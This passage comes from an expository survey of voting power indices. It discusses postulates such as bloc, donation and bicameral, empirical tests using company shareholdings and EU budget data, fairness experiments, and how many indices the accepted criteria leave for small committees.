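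Laruelle and Valenciano suggest a parliament with three small left-wing parties and a large right-wing one, seat 4. If all four parties vote by coin toss, seat 4 has three times as much power as each of the others, 3/4 against 1/4. Voting in left and right camps on every proposal is an extreme case, but the order of power reverses well before that. If the parties vote in camps on more than a third of proposals and toss coins on the rest, each small party has more power than seat 4.

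In the bicameral case, they test only whether adding a second chamber can reverse the ranking of two members of the first. If the chambers vote independently, a member's decisiveness in the whole parliament is their decisiveness in their own chamber times the probability that the other chamber passes the bill. The ranking therefore stays the same as long as that probability is above zero.

This also explains why the Shapley–Shubik index fails. When voters share a leaning, another chamber's consent is a sign that the proposal is popular. Adding a single person whose consent every bill needs to [3; 2, 1, 1] means multiplying each chance by t before averaging. A's power is then the average of t(2t − t²), which is 5/12, and B's is the average of t(t − t²), which is 1/12. The ratio rises from 4 to 5 because A's veto counts for more on popular proposals and B's vote counts for less. This correctly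 describes how votes are related under homogeneity, so calling it a paradox amounts to rejecting homogeneity.

### An ally who always votes the same way

The bloc postulate describes a merger as a new voting rule, in which one voter casts another's vote. Laruelle and Valenciano object that this turns a change of behaviour into a change of rule, and that their model can keep the rule and change the probabilities instead. In that case, as one would expect, a voter never becomes less successful by gaining a follower, but can become less decisive.

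In their example three voters decide by majority. The pattern in which voters 1 and 3 vote yes and voter 2 votes no has probability 9/16, and each of the other seven patterns has probability 1/16. Voter 1 is decisive with probability 3/4. If voter 2 starts to copy voter 1, that probability drops to 1/4, because the vote is now often unanimous and then no single vote matters.

Meanwhile, voter 1's success rises from 7/8 to 1. Laruelle and Valenciano see no paradox because the two quantities are different. They think success has received too little attention, though it may matter more to voters.

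But the fall to 1/4 is wrong as a measure of influence. If voter 2 really does copy voter 1, voter 1 controls two of three votes and is a dictator. The calculation gives a lower figure because it changes voter 1's vote while holding voter 2's fixed. The older method, which treats the pair as one voter, gives voter 1 a decisiveness of 1 and seems better suited to this case than Laruelle and Valenciano's replacement.

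### Influence when votes depend on each other

The 2007 workshop note *Voting power when voters' independence is not assumed* raises the same difficulty in general form. If a voter acts independently of the others, decisiveness has a clear meaning as influence, because it is the rate at which the chance of a proposal passing rises with that voter's probability of voting yes. In [3; 2, 1, 1], if the other two voters toss coins, raising A's probability of voting yes from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of passing by 0.1 × 3/4, or 0.075.

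The note then describes five voters who decide by majority but never split three to two, with each of the twelve remaining voting patterns equally likely. No voter is ever critical, so everyone's decisiveness is zero, yet it would be absurd to call them all powerless. Success also fails as a measure of power, because a null player who happens to share a dictator's tastes gets its way as often as the dictator does without having any influence.

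Decisiveness does measure what its definition states, since changing one vote in this committee would alter nothing. But it does not measure power for voters whose votes depend on each other, which limits the claim to have replaced vague notions of power with a precise one. The note suggests that the a priori concept of power may be too individualistic for such cases, but it offers no substitute.

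This objection largely doesn't apply to Straffin's homogeneity assumption, because everyone votes independently once t is fixed. The Shapley–Shubik index is then a voter's genuine influence, averaged over proposals of different popularity.

A newer approach defines influence through preferences instead of votes. De Luca (2025) reports in *Mapping Power Relations* that Görlach and Motz (2024) measure a player's power by how much the probabilities of the outcomes change when other preferences replace the player's own. In voting, their measure reduces to the classical indices, including Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf. The researcher must choose which alternative preferences to consider, and De Luca objects that this leaves the result to the researcher's discretion.

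### How much the postulates filter

Laruelle and Valenciano conclude that the postulates are sensible requirements, since measures with quite different meanings satisfy them, but that they are undemanding for the same reason. Semivalues satisfy every postulate in the table except the bicameral one, and even success, which is not a measure of power, satisfies most of them under mild conditions. They ask from which set of measures the postulates are supposed to select the best. Testing measures of a notion that nobody has specified seems to them "very dubious (not to say metaphysical)", and they think it appears to work only because the literature contains a few scattered indices to test.

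Felsenthal and Machover defend testing indices against postulates, arguing that axioms have not produced a conclusive case for any index but that reasonable postulates can at least eliminate some. They also think "very good common-sense arguments" support particular postulates, such as the postulate that a bloc should be no weaker than its strongest member.

Laruelle and Valenciano understate how far their results support the donation and bloc postulates. If decisiveness, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome, satisfies both postulates however people vote, then an index that violates either one cannot measure decisiveness under any single assumption about how people vote. The normalised Banzhaf, Johnston, Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices all violate both. The postulates can therefore be used to identify indices that are not probabilities of this kind, including some whose formulas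 look as if they were. They don't help in choosing between the Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, or among the other semivalues.

The bicameral postulate does help there, more than the table suggests, if one applies it in its original form and requires the ratio between two members' power to stay the same. Adding a blocker to [3; 2, 1, 1] leaves the ratio between A and B unchanged only if

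$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[t^2]}{\mathrm{E}[t]}=\frac{\mathrm{E}[t^3]}{\mathrm{E}[t^2]}$$

This forces t to be the same every time, except for proposals that everyone is sure to reject, and other voting rules, such as [2; 2, 1, 1], exclude that exception too. Among the regular semivalues that work for committees of all sizes, the postulate therefore leaves only those in which everyone votes yes independently with the same fixed probability. If yes and no are also equally likely, only the Penrose–Banzhaf measure remains.

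Accepting the bicameral postulate is therefore equivalent to assuming that votes are independent. The two methods lead to the same choice here, but the behavioural one makes that assumption easier to see.

### When semivalues disagree about who is stronger

For many purposes the order of the voters matters more than the exact values. Saari and Sieberg, in *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices* (2000), found a 15-player game for which different indices produce more than a trillion of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible strict rankings. They also found that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings always agree in three-player games but can differ in larger ones. Merlin and Laruelle, in *Different least square values, different rankings* (2002), found games in which several semivalues rank the players in completely different ways.

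Laruelle and Valenciano think this is surprising only if misunderstood, since each semivalue describes a different voting behaviour and behaviour affects a voter's chance of being decisive. They also report, from the 2002 work, that all semivalues rank the voters identically in any weighted game. This follows from the same matching of critical positions that makes the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices respect dominance, though a semivalue that gives some coalition sizes no weight can produce a tie.

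The same holds for any rule in which every two voters are comparable. The EU Council's qualified majority rule is not a weighted game, but it counts both states and their populations, so a more populous state can replace a less populous one in any winning coalition and the coalition still wins. Every semivalue therefore ranks the member states by population, possibly with ties. *On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues* (Carreras and Freixas, 2008) examines when such agreement occurs.

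Indices can disagree about which of two voters has more power when the voters are strong in different circumstances. This is true of X and Y, whose order the Shapley–Shubik index reversed when a second chamber joined theirs. X needs only P to pass a proposal, while Y needs four of the six others. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which corresponds to everyone voting yes with probability 0.5, puts X ahead. If that probability is 0.7, Y decides the outcome with probability 0.334 and X with probability 0.290. X is ahead when yes votes are less likely, because one ally is easier to find than four, and Y is ahead once the probability of a yes vote exceeds about 0.65. Which of them has more power therefore depends on how readily the chamber approves proposals, which the voting rule does not specify.

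## 2002 to 2025: can data and experiments choose the criteria?

Researchers can observe how readily a chamber approves proposals, so data might settle questions that the voting rule leaves open. They have compared power indices with events in real institutions since the 1950s. But nobody can measure power directly, so they need separate evidence of who has it, which is difficult to find.

Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, lists three early attempts to test power indices on legislatures. William Riker followed deputies who changed party in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, and found no sign that they gained power on the Shapley–Shubik index by moving. Holler compared the Banzhaf index of Finnish parties with signs of real power, such as taking part in government. Brams looked at how disagreements between the US House and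 Senate ended, and found that the Banzhaf index described the balance between them better than Shapley–Shubik did. It is hard to separate the effects of a voting rule from those of a legislature's politicians and circumstances, which change over the years.

### Who controls a company

Leech therefore compared many similar voting bodies at one time. He collected data on shareholdings above 0.25 per cent in 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986, leaving out companies with a majority owner. Each share carries a vote, and he assumed that ordinary decisions need half of the votes. He had no data on smaller holdings, so he calculated the indices twice, once with the remaining shares in as few hands as possible and once with them spread among infinitely many tiny owners.

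Leech's independent evidence came from studies of corporate control. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means used contested shareholder votes and the opinions of Wall Street insiders to judge who controlled large American corporations. They concluded that about 20 per cent of the votes was usually enough for control. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules set the threshold at 30 per cent. Leech turned these opinions into criteria for the largest shareholder's index. The index should almost always be close to 1 when the holding is above 30 per cent, often when it is between 20 and 30 per cent, sometimes when it is between 15 and 20 per cent, and virtually never when it is below 15 per cent. It should also rise with the largest holding and usually fall as the second largest grows.

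The Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices differ much more for one company, Sun Life, than for another, Liberty. Sun Life's largest shareholder had 22 per cent and the next had 3.5, while Liberty's two largest had almost 23 per cent each. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the largest shareholder 28 per cent of the power in Sun Life and 25 in Liberty. The normalised Banzhaf index gives at least 98 per cent in Sun Life, but only 20 to 23 in Liberty, because another shareholder is equally large.

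The table counts the companies whose largest shareholder has an index of 0.9 or more. Where two numbers appear, they come from the two assumptions about small owners.

| Largest holding | Companies | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 40% | 19 | 3 or 4 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0 | 14 or 15 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0 | 7 or 14 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0 | 0 or 3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

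Leech concludes that the Shapley–Shubik index should be rejected as an empirical measure and that the results give no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. The first conclusion follows from his criteria, but the second is generous. Under those criteria, the index should "often" be high when the largest shareholding is between 20 and 30 per cent, but the Banzhaf index is high in at most one such company in six. Above 30 per cent it should "almost always" be high, but it is high in about two thirds of companies. Leech allows for exceptions where a rival prevents control, and in 26 of these 49 companies the second shareholder did have more than 10 per cent. But he had no evidence about who controlled each company, so we cannot tell justified exceptions from errors of the index.

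### What the company data test

The two indices differ here because of what they assume about small shareholders. If thousands of them toss coins, their votes split almost evenly, and a bloc of 22 per cent carries nearly every decision. If they share a leaning, as under Straffin's homogeneity assumption, the large shareholder is powerless whenever the others lean clearly one way. Suppose one shareholder has a share w of the votes, less than half, and tiny owners hold the rest. When a fraction t of their votes is in favour, the large shareholder decides the outcome only if

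$$\frac{1/2-w}{1-w}<t<\frac{1/2}{1-w}$$

Since every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability is the length of this interval, w/(1 − w). A shareholder with 20 per cent therefore has a Shapley–Shubik index of 25 per cent, however many small owners there are.

Leech's evidence therefore counts more against homogeneity, the assumption that shareholders share a leaning about the proposal, than for the assumption that they vote as if by tossing coins. In Berle and Means's account, a minority owner gains control by collecting voting rights from scattered owners, who fit neither assumption because they hand over their votes.

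The coin-toss assumption also gives strange results. Suppose one shareholder owns 5 per cent of a company and 10,000 small owners hold equal shares of the rest. The small owners' yes votes will almost never stray more than 2.5 percentage points from an even split, so the large shareholder decides practically every vote and has nearly all the normalised Banzhaf power. This violates Leech's criterion for holdings below 15 per cent. The companies in his sample avoid the problem because they also have medium-sized shareholders, whose votes cancel out less reliably.

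### Budget shares in the European Union

Leech's test concerns influence (I-power). He excluded decisions on dividing profits, because a shareholder with an index close to 1 could then take everything from the majority. The obvious place to test power as a share of a prize (P-power) is a body that distributes money.

Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, asked whether voting power in the Council explains each member's share of European Union budget spending. Under the hypothesis that Widgrén (2006), in *Budget allocation in an expanding EU*, calls power politics, governments try to maximise their receipts, so voting power alone can explain the allocation. The alternative is that members receive money according to need, especially in farming and where incomes are low. Using data for 1976 to 2001, Kauppi and Widgrén attributed at least 60 per cent of spending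 to power politics, and as much as 90 per cent when they used power measures that let members with similar preferences vote together.

Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2015), in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, extended the data to 2012, giving 575 observations, one per member per year. They explained a member's budget share by its power, its share of the Union's farm output and its income per head relative to the Union's. They also compared the Shapley–Shubik index with the nucleolus, a solution for cooperative games that David Schmeidler proposed in 1969.

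The nucleolus is based on how much the members of each coalition receive compared with what they could secure on their own. It is the division that treats the worst-treated coalition as well as possible, then the next worst, and so on. In [3; 2, 1, 1] A gets the whole prize, because A needs only one partner and B and C can undercut each other until neither gets anything. The nucleolus can therefore give zero to a voter who is not a null player. In the Council of 1973 it gave the four largest members a quarter each and the other five nothing.

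| Model of budget shares | Variation explained with Shapley–Shubik | With the nucleolus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 88% | 84% |
| Simple, with effects of enlargement | 88% | 87% |
| Corrected for the British rebate | 87% | 81% |
| Corrected, with effects of enlargement | 88% | 87% |

The Shapley–Shubik index fits slightly better than the nucleolus in these models. In the statistical model that best suits the data, the two fit almost equally well, and the nucleolus fits slightly better once the shares include the British rebate and similar payments. The Banzhaf and Johnston indices explain about as much, but many of the other variables have no significant effect in the models that use them. Results for the Public Good and Deegan–Packel indices vary more with the choice of model. None of these four indices does better than the Shapley–Shubik index or the nucleolus.

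The choice of index affects the estimated importance of power. In the simplest model, a member whose Shapley–Shubik index was one standard deviation higher received 2.6 percentage points more of the budget. With the nucleolus, the difference was 1.4 points, and needs mattered more. Zaporozhets and colleagues conclude that Kauppi and Widgrén overstated the role of power.

Differences this small cannot settle a dispute over criteria. The models also omit population. Larger members have more votes, but they also have more people and regions to spend money on, so part of the apparent effect of power may be an effect of size. Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus mainly for theoretical reasons. It equals the expected payoffs in Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining model if each member's probability of making a proposal equals its nucleolus share, and no member can object that a partner would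 offer it a better deal.

### One researcher, two indices

Recent applied studies use such evidence to choose among power indices. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, studies the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, where the votes of 191 countries depend mainly on their financial contributions. She rejects the Shapley–Shubik index because Leech found that it understates the largest member's influence in bodies with a few large voters and many small ones.

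She gives the example of a voter with 20 per cent of the votes, where the other voters split the rest equally and a proposal needs half to pass. The large voter has 48 per cent of the normalised Banzhaf power when there are 50 small voters, 91 per cent when there are 150, and 99.9 per cent when there are 300. Its share under the Shapley–Shubik index stays close to 25 per cent throughout. She also calculates the Banzhaf index for thresholds from 50 to 87 per cent, and finds that power matches the voting weights most closely at 58 or 59 per cent.

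Leech's evidence supports this choice only if the Fund's governors behave like shareholders. Most governors are finance ministers or heads of central banks, and they are less likely than small shareholders to ignore a vote or sign it away. One could also doubt the Banzhaf index in such a body because it gives 99.9 per cent of the power to a voter with a fifth of the votes.

Petróczy and Csató (2026) choose the Shapley–Shubik index in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. They think the members' preferences are similar, because support from some countries makes it more likely that others will agree, but they do not measure how often governments vote alike.

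They also cite a 2018 model by Kurz and colleagues, in which citizens have preferred positions on a scale and each delegate represents the middle position in their own country. In large countries whose citizens think alike, a delegate's chance of being decisive approaches the Shapley–Shubik index. This model assumes that positions are independent between countries, while the first argument for the index assumes that countries tend to agree, so a critic of one argument need not reject the other.

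In both studies the main argument is about how members behave, not about which postulates the index satisfies, and the practical results also depend on assumptions about behaviour. Petróczy and Csató find that different thresholds could raise the share of winning coalitions in the Council from 13.2 to 20.8 per cent without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5 per cent. A reader who thinks governments vote independently would have to repeat the calculation with the Banzhaf measure.

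### How impartial observers divide money

Experiments can test axioms more directly by checking whether people obey them when dividing money. de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, had observers divide money among three other people. Each recipient had a basket of fictitious objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, and certain combinations of baskets were worth money. The observers saw only what each pair and all three together could earn. They were paid the same whatever they chose, so they had no financial reason to favour anyone.

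In one version the recipients earned their objects in a quiz, and in another they received them at random. A third version asked how three musicians should share the fee for a concert, given what each duo could have earned. Each observer made seven decisions. Two of the seven games are voting rules with a prize attached. In one, the first two recipients earn 60 dollars together and the third adds nothing, as in u<sub>AB</sub>. In the other, the first recipient earns 40 dollars with either or both of the others, as in [3; 2, 1, 1].

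On average, the observers respected symmetry and gave more to recipients who contributed more. When a group's earnings rose, they gave its members more. They also respected additivity. For example, when the earnings in one game were the average of those in two others, the observers' division was roughly the average of their divisions in those two games. But they gave money to the recipient who added nothing, which violates the null player property.

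For the games in this experiment, efficiency, symmetry and additivity together leave only mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split:

$$x_i=\delta\,Sh_i(v)+(1-\delta)\,\frac{v(N)}{n}$$

Here Sh<sub>i</sub>(v) is the Shapley value and δ is its weight. A null player's Shapley value is zero, so the mixture gives that player (1 − δ)v(N)/n, which violates the null player property unless δ is 1. In the quiz version, δ was about 0.37, and the formula explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in average choices. Random assignment gave a similar estimate of δ, but the estimate for the musicians was about 50 per cent larger.

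| Division in dollars | u<sub>AB</sub>, prize of 60 | [3; 2, 1, 1], prize of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split | 20, 20, 20 | 13.33 each |
| Shapley value | 30, 30, 0 | 26.67, 6.67, 6.67 |
| Mixture with δ = 0.37 | 23.70, 23.70, 12.60 | 18.27, 10.87, 10.87 |
| Nucleolus | 30, 30, 0 | 40, 0, 0 |

Abe used the equal split only as an artificial example in an independence proof, but observers in the quiz and random versions gave it more weight than they gave the Shapley value.

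d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, repeated the exercise online with a wider set of games, in which some people could also earn money alone. After removing careless answers, they had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another. The mixture no longer described the choices well, because participants paid much more attention to what each person could earn alone than the Shapley value does.

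Additivity failed as well. Under the Shapley axioms, raising everyone's individual earnings by the same amount should not change the division if the earnings of pairs and of the whole group stay the same. Divisions stayed the same in only 58 per cent of such comparisons, and most of those came from people who always divided equally. De Clippel and Rozen's evidence for additivity may therefore depend on games in which nobody can earn anything alone.

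| Condition | Divisions that satisfied it |
| --- | --- |
| Equal pay for people with identical roles | 87% |
| At least as much for anyone who contributes at least as much to every group | 89% and 96% in the two experiments |
| Nothing for a null player | 11% |

Participants nearly always respected the second condition, which corresponds to the dominance postulate that Holler disputes, but they rarely respected the null player property, which nearly every theorist accepts. However, a participant who gives 10 coins to someone who added nothing is judging what that person deserves, not whether they affected the result. The experiments are good evidence about what people consider fair, which may matter to anyone who uses an index to divide money. They don't justify assigning power to a null player such as Luxembourg in the Council of 1958.

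### When players bargain for themselves

Observers have nothing to gain, so their choices do not show what voters would get by bargaining. Other laboratory experiments let participants negotiate over the money. Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering published the earliest in 1954, in which groups of four to seven people bargained face to face. According to d'Eon and Larson, participants often split the money equally, and those in strong positions rarely used their advantage.

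De Clippel and Rozen describe a more structured experiment by Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten (2012). Three players played a game 40 times, and in each round the procedure appointed one of them to divide the earnings. The appointed player always took more than the others or split the money equally. When that player was not the strongest, the result differed from every solution they considered, including the Shapley value and the nucleolus.

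No power index comes consistently close to these payoffs. They are relevant to P-power, but they also reflect players' habits of sharing equally, retaliating and thinking about later rounds. As de Clippel and Rozen note, players who make aggressive demands tend to face aggressive demands in return. An index that fitted such payoffs would reflect a particular bargaining procedure as well as the rule that determines which coalitions can win.

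### Can behaviour refute an a priori index?

The studies so far assume that an index can be wrong about what people do. Garrett and Tsebelis assumed something similar when they argued that power indices are useless for the European Union. Besides making the mistaken calculation about the Mediterranean bloc, they objected that the indices ignore governments' preferences. They thought only coalitions of members with neighbouring positions can form, so an index that counts all coalitions includes many that will never occur.

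Felsenthal and Machover agree that the indices ignore preferences, and say they are meant to. People who design a constitution should not tailor it to the present governments, whose policies and alliances will change. Preferences also depend on the subject. Britain and Spain, for example, may be far apart on fishing but close on something else. The indices therefore work behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Felsenthal and Machover do not object to studying actual power, but they think of it as something that present preferences add to the power that comes from the rule, so the a priori value serves as a benchmark.

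They support this with a measure that Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed in 1999 to take preferences into account. Each voter has an ideal policy and votes for the proposal or the status quo, whichever is closer to that ideal. A voter is powerful if outcomes are on average closer to their ideal than to a null player's.

Let r be the average distance from a voter's ideal to the closer of the two options, and R the average distance to the other. If all positions are random, independent and spread evenly over a perfectly symmetric space, such as a circle, each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. By Penrose's identity, voter i gets the closer option with probability (1 + PB<sub>i</sub>)/2, so the expected distance is

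$$\Delta_i=\frac{1-PB_i}{2}\,R+\frac{1+PB_i}{2}\,r$$

For a null player the distance is (R + r)/2. The proportion by which voter i improves on this is

$$\frac{(R+r)/2-\Delta_i}{(R+r)/2}=\frac{R-r}{R+r}\,PB_i$$

which is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure times a constant. Felsenthal and Machover see this as a vindication of that measure. It is a weaker confirmation than it looks, because random and independent positions in a symmetric space amount to independent coin tosses, the assumption that defines the measure in the first place.

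Researchers continued to disagree over whether preferences belong in a definition of power. Braham and Holler argued that power is an ability, like the solubility of salt, and exists whether or not anyone wants to use it. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that what one player can achieve often depends on what others want. Their example is the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, whose ability to buy engineering parts and chemicals with oil money depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with them.

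Napel and Widgrén also point out that engineers use the Penrose–Banzhaf formula to measure how much a machine's reliability depends on each of its parts. Politicians, unlike machine parts, anticipate one another's behaviour. Napel and Widgrén still accept the classical indices where members simply vote yes or no at the same time. They allow preferences to be random, so their approach can also ignore who currently holds office, but it adds the procedure, including who makes proposals and how others respond.

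Felsenthal and Machover's defence is sound for a claim about the voting rule alone. If an index describes the power that a rule gives to unknown voters, the budget shares of particular governments can neither refute nor confirm it. So someone who uses the veil of ignorance to dismiss Garrett and Tsebelis's objection cannot then cite Leech's company data as evidence that the Banzhaf measure is the right a priori index. Those data can help someone choose an index for British companies, where something is known about how shareholders behave. For a council whose future members are unknown, the choice still depends on arguments about the criteria.

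## 2014 to 2018: how many indices the accepted criteria leave

When data cannot settle the choice of an a priori index, the criteria must settle it, and one can count how many indices they leave. In his 2018 comment, Kurz judged that too few properties are widely accepted to narrow the candidates to a "manageable (parametric) class". A parametric class is a family of indices that differ only in a few numbers, such as the semivalues for a committee of a given size. For small committees, one can test his judgement by checking every voting rule.

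### What the published lists have in common

Published lists of what a power index must satisfy differ. In *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power*, Herne and Nurmi (1993) calculated how much power Finland, Norway and Sweden would have in the Council of Ministers of the European Community. They adopted four requirements, which they attribute to Allingham. The index must not change when voters are relabelled, must give a null player zero, must give voters with identical roles the same value, and must give a voter with more votes at least as much power as one with fewer. The third requirement follows from the first, because swapping two voters with identical roles leaves the voting rule unchanged.

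Kaniovski and Kurz's coherent index has to meet more conditions, which they take from Freixas and Gambarelli. One is the strict form of monotonicity, which they call strong monotonicity. They consider the list essentially equivalent to the "minimal adequacy postulate" in Felsenthal and Machover's 1998 book. The table also includes Braham and Steffen's list.

| Requirement | Herne and Nurmi | Braham and Steffen | Kurz | Kaniovski and Kurz |
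| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Null player gets zero | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Positivity | | | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | | | yes | yes |
| More weight, at least as much power | yes | | | yes, in the strict form |
| Adding a null player changes nothing | | yes | | |

Only symmetry and the null player property appear in all four lists, and they exclude very little. An index that gives every player zero in every game satisfies both, and also satisfies the full lists of Herne and Nurmi and of Braham and Steffen. Positivity is needed to exclude it.

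Kurz's four criteria exclude some published indices. The König–Bräuninger index is the share of all winning coalitions that contain a given voter. A null player belongs to exactly half of them, so it gets 1/2, while a dictator gets 1. Kurz shows that no voter's value under this index is more than twice another's. The Tijs index gives 1 to each blocker and 0 to every other voter, so it violates positivity in every rule without a blocker. Efficiency excludes the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and Coleman's two measures unless each is divided by its total.

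### Every rule for three voters

The 18 simple games for three voters reduce to eight when games that differ only in who plays which role are counted as one. All eight are weighted, as *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (2020) notes for committees of up to three. The table shows what Kurz's four criteria require in each.

| Rule | Who can pass a proposal | Values of A, B and C |
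| --- | --- | --- |
| [1; 1, 0, 0] | A alone | 1, 0, 0 |
| [1; 1, 1, 0] | A or B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| [2; 1, 1, 0] | A and B together | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| [1; 1, 1, 1] | Anyone | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| [2; 1, 1, 1] | Any two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| [3; 1, 1, 1] | All three together | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1] | A with B or C | 1 − 2x, x, x |
| [2; 2, 1, 1] | A alone, or B and C together | 1 − 2y, y, y |

Null players get zero, voters with identical roles get equal values, and the values sum to 1. These criteria determine the values for six of the eight rules. In the other two, A has a different role from B and C, so x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1/2. The indices for three voters that satisfy all four criteria therefore correspond to the points of a square.

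Other conditions cut the square down:

- Local monotonicity requires A to get at least as much as B in both rules, so x and y are at most 1/3. This leaves four ninths of the square.
- The donation postulate leaves a quarter of it. If A in [3; 2, 1, 1] gives half a vote to B, only A and B together can still reach the quota, and each then has half the power. A must not have gained, so A's value was at least 1/2 before the gift, and x is at most 1/4. A similar gift from A to B in [2; 3, 1, 1], which is the same rule as [2; 2, 1, 1], limits y to 1/4.
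- Self-duality forces x and y to be equal, because each of the two rules is the dual of the other.
- The transfer axiom forces both to be 1/6.

The next table places seven indices in the square.

| Index | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Johnston | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Public Good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Felsenthal | 1/4 | 0 |
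| Nucleolus | 0 | 1/4 |

The nucleolus values use Kurz's definition, which does not guarantee a player what it could earn alone. All seven indices satisfy local monotonicity here, because three voters are too few for the reversals that the Public Good and Deegan–Packel indices produce in larger committees. The Public Good Index only just satisfies it. In [2; 2, 1, 1] it gives each player a third, although A can pass a proposal alone, so it fails strong monotonicity and the donation postulate.

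The nucleolus satisfies strong monotonicity with three voters but violates it when a null player is added. In [3; 2, 1, 1, 0] it gives zero to both B and the null player, although B can sometimes make a proposal pass and the null player never can.

### Four voters and more

With three voters, Kurz's judgement is too pessimistic, since two numbers describe every admissible index. Larger committees quickly need more. In a weighted game, voters with the same role get the same value and the total is fixed, so the number of free values is one less than the number of different roles among the voters who matter. The four property owners have three roles, which leaves two free values, the second owner's share and the share that each of the two smallest owners gets.

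There are 28 simple games for four voters up to relabelling, of which 25 are weighted. Checking each one shows that the four criteria determine the index completely in 12 games and leave a total of 20 free numbers in the other 16. The family planning a weekend trip is one of the 12. Swapping the parents with the children leaves the rule unchanged, so symmetry gives all four members 1/4, even though father and daughter are not interchangeable. Adding self-duality would reduce the 20 free numbers to 11, and adding the transfer axiom would fix all of them.

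For larger committees, one can still find a lower limit on how many numbers Kurz's criteria leave free. They leave none free in a weighted game only if all the voters who matter have the same role, so that any k of them can pass a proposal. With nine voters, only 45 of some 993 million weighted games are like this, and the criteria leave at least one number free in all the others.

Not all simple games are weighted. A complete game is a simple game in which, of any two voters, at least one dominates the other. With six voters there are 1,171 complete games, of which 1,111 are weighted. With nine voters there are about 284 billion complete games, and checking each of them for weights would take too long, according to *On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games* (2011). According to *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016), nobody had yet counted all the simple games for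 nine voters.

The freedom to choose an index grows with the number of rules because the four criteria, and local monotonicity, apply to one rule at a time. Symmetry connects a rule only with relabelled copies of itself. Since no criterion in the coherent list requires an index to treat similar rules similarly, someone could use the Shapley–Shubik index for committees with an odd number of members and the normalised Banzhaf index for the rest, and still satisfy the whole list.

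Adding more criteria of this kind cannot reduce the candidates to two or three, either. Freixas and Kurz point out that, for several of the main properties, every weighted average of two indices that have the property also has it. As long as the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices both pass, so do infinitely many others, including the index halfway between them, which gives B 11/60 in [3; 2, 1, 1].

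Conditions that relate an index's values under different voting rules leave far fewer indices. Einy and Haimanko showed that an index with symmetry, the null player property and the transfer axiom depends on only n numbers, where n is the number of voters. For nine voters, that means nine numbers instead of more than 993 million, and adding efficiency fixes all nine. But theorists do not agree on these conditions. The transfer axiom is the version of linearity for simple games, and Kurz writes that he likes linearity as a mathematician but is not convinced that every application needs it.

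### Indices made from weights

Some of the many remaining indices are very different from the familiar ones. Freixas and Kaniovski's index uses only the smallest whole-number weights that produce a voting rule. Kaniovski and Kurz instead average all the weights that produce it.

The calculation is short for [3; 2, 1, 1]. Let a, b and c be the weights of A, B and C, scaled to sum to 1. The weights produce this rule if each of the winning pairs AB and AC weighs more than the losing coalitions A and BC. AB outweighs A if b is positive, and AC outweighs A if c is positive. AB outweighs BC if a is greater than c, and AC outweighs BC if a is greater than b. So the conditions are

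$$b>0,\qquad c>0,\qquad a>b,\qquad a>c$$

The weights that meet them fill a four-sided area with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The line from the first corner to the last divides it into two triangles of equal size, and the average point of a triangle is the mean of its corners. The average of the whole area is therefore

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\tfrac{5}{18},\tfrac{2}{18}\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\tfrac{2}{18},\tfrac{5}{18}\right)=\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\tfrac{7}{36},\tfrac{7}{36}\right)$$

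Kaniovski and Kurz call this the average weight index and also check it with whole votes. There are 1,601 ways to distribute 100 votes that produce the rule, and across them A holds an average of 60.9 per cent of the votes. With 100,000 votes the average is 61.11 per cent, which matches 11/18 to four digits.

The average representation index averages over quotas as well as weights. A set of weights counts for more when the gap between the heaviest losing coalition and the lightest winning one is wider, because more quotas then work with it. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the gap is widest for the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the average moves towards them. Two further versions allow only weights that are equal for voters with identical roles.

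| What the index averages in [3; 2, 1, 1] | A | B and C, each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 11/18 | 7/36 |
| All weights and quotas | 7/12 | 5/24 |
| Weights that are equal for identical roles | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Weights and quotas, with equal weights for identical roles | 11/18 | 7/36 |
| Smallest whole-number weights | 1/2 | 1/4 |

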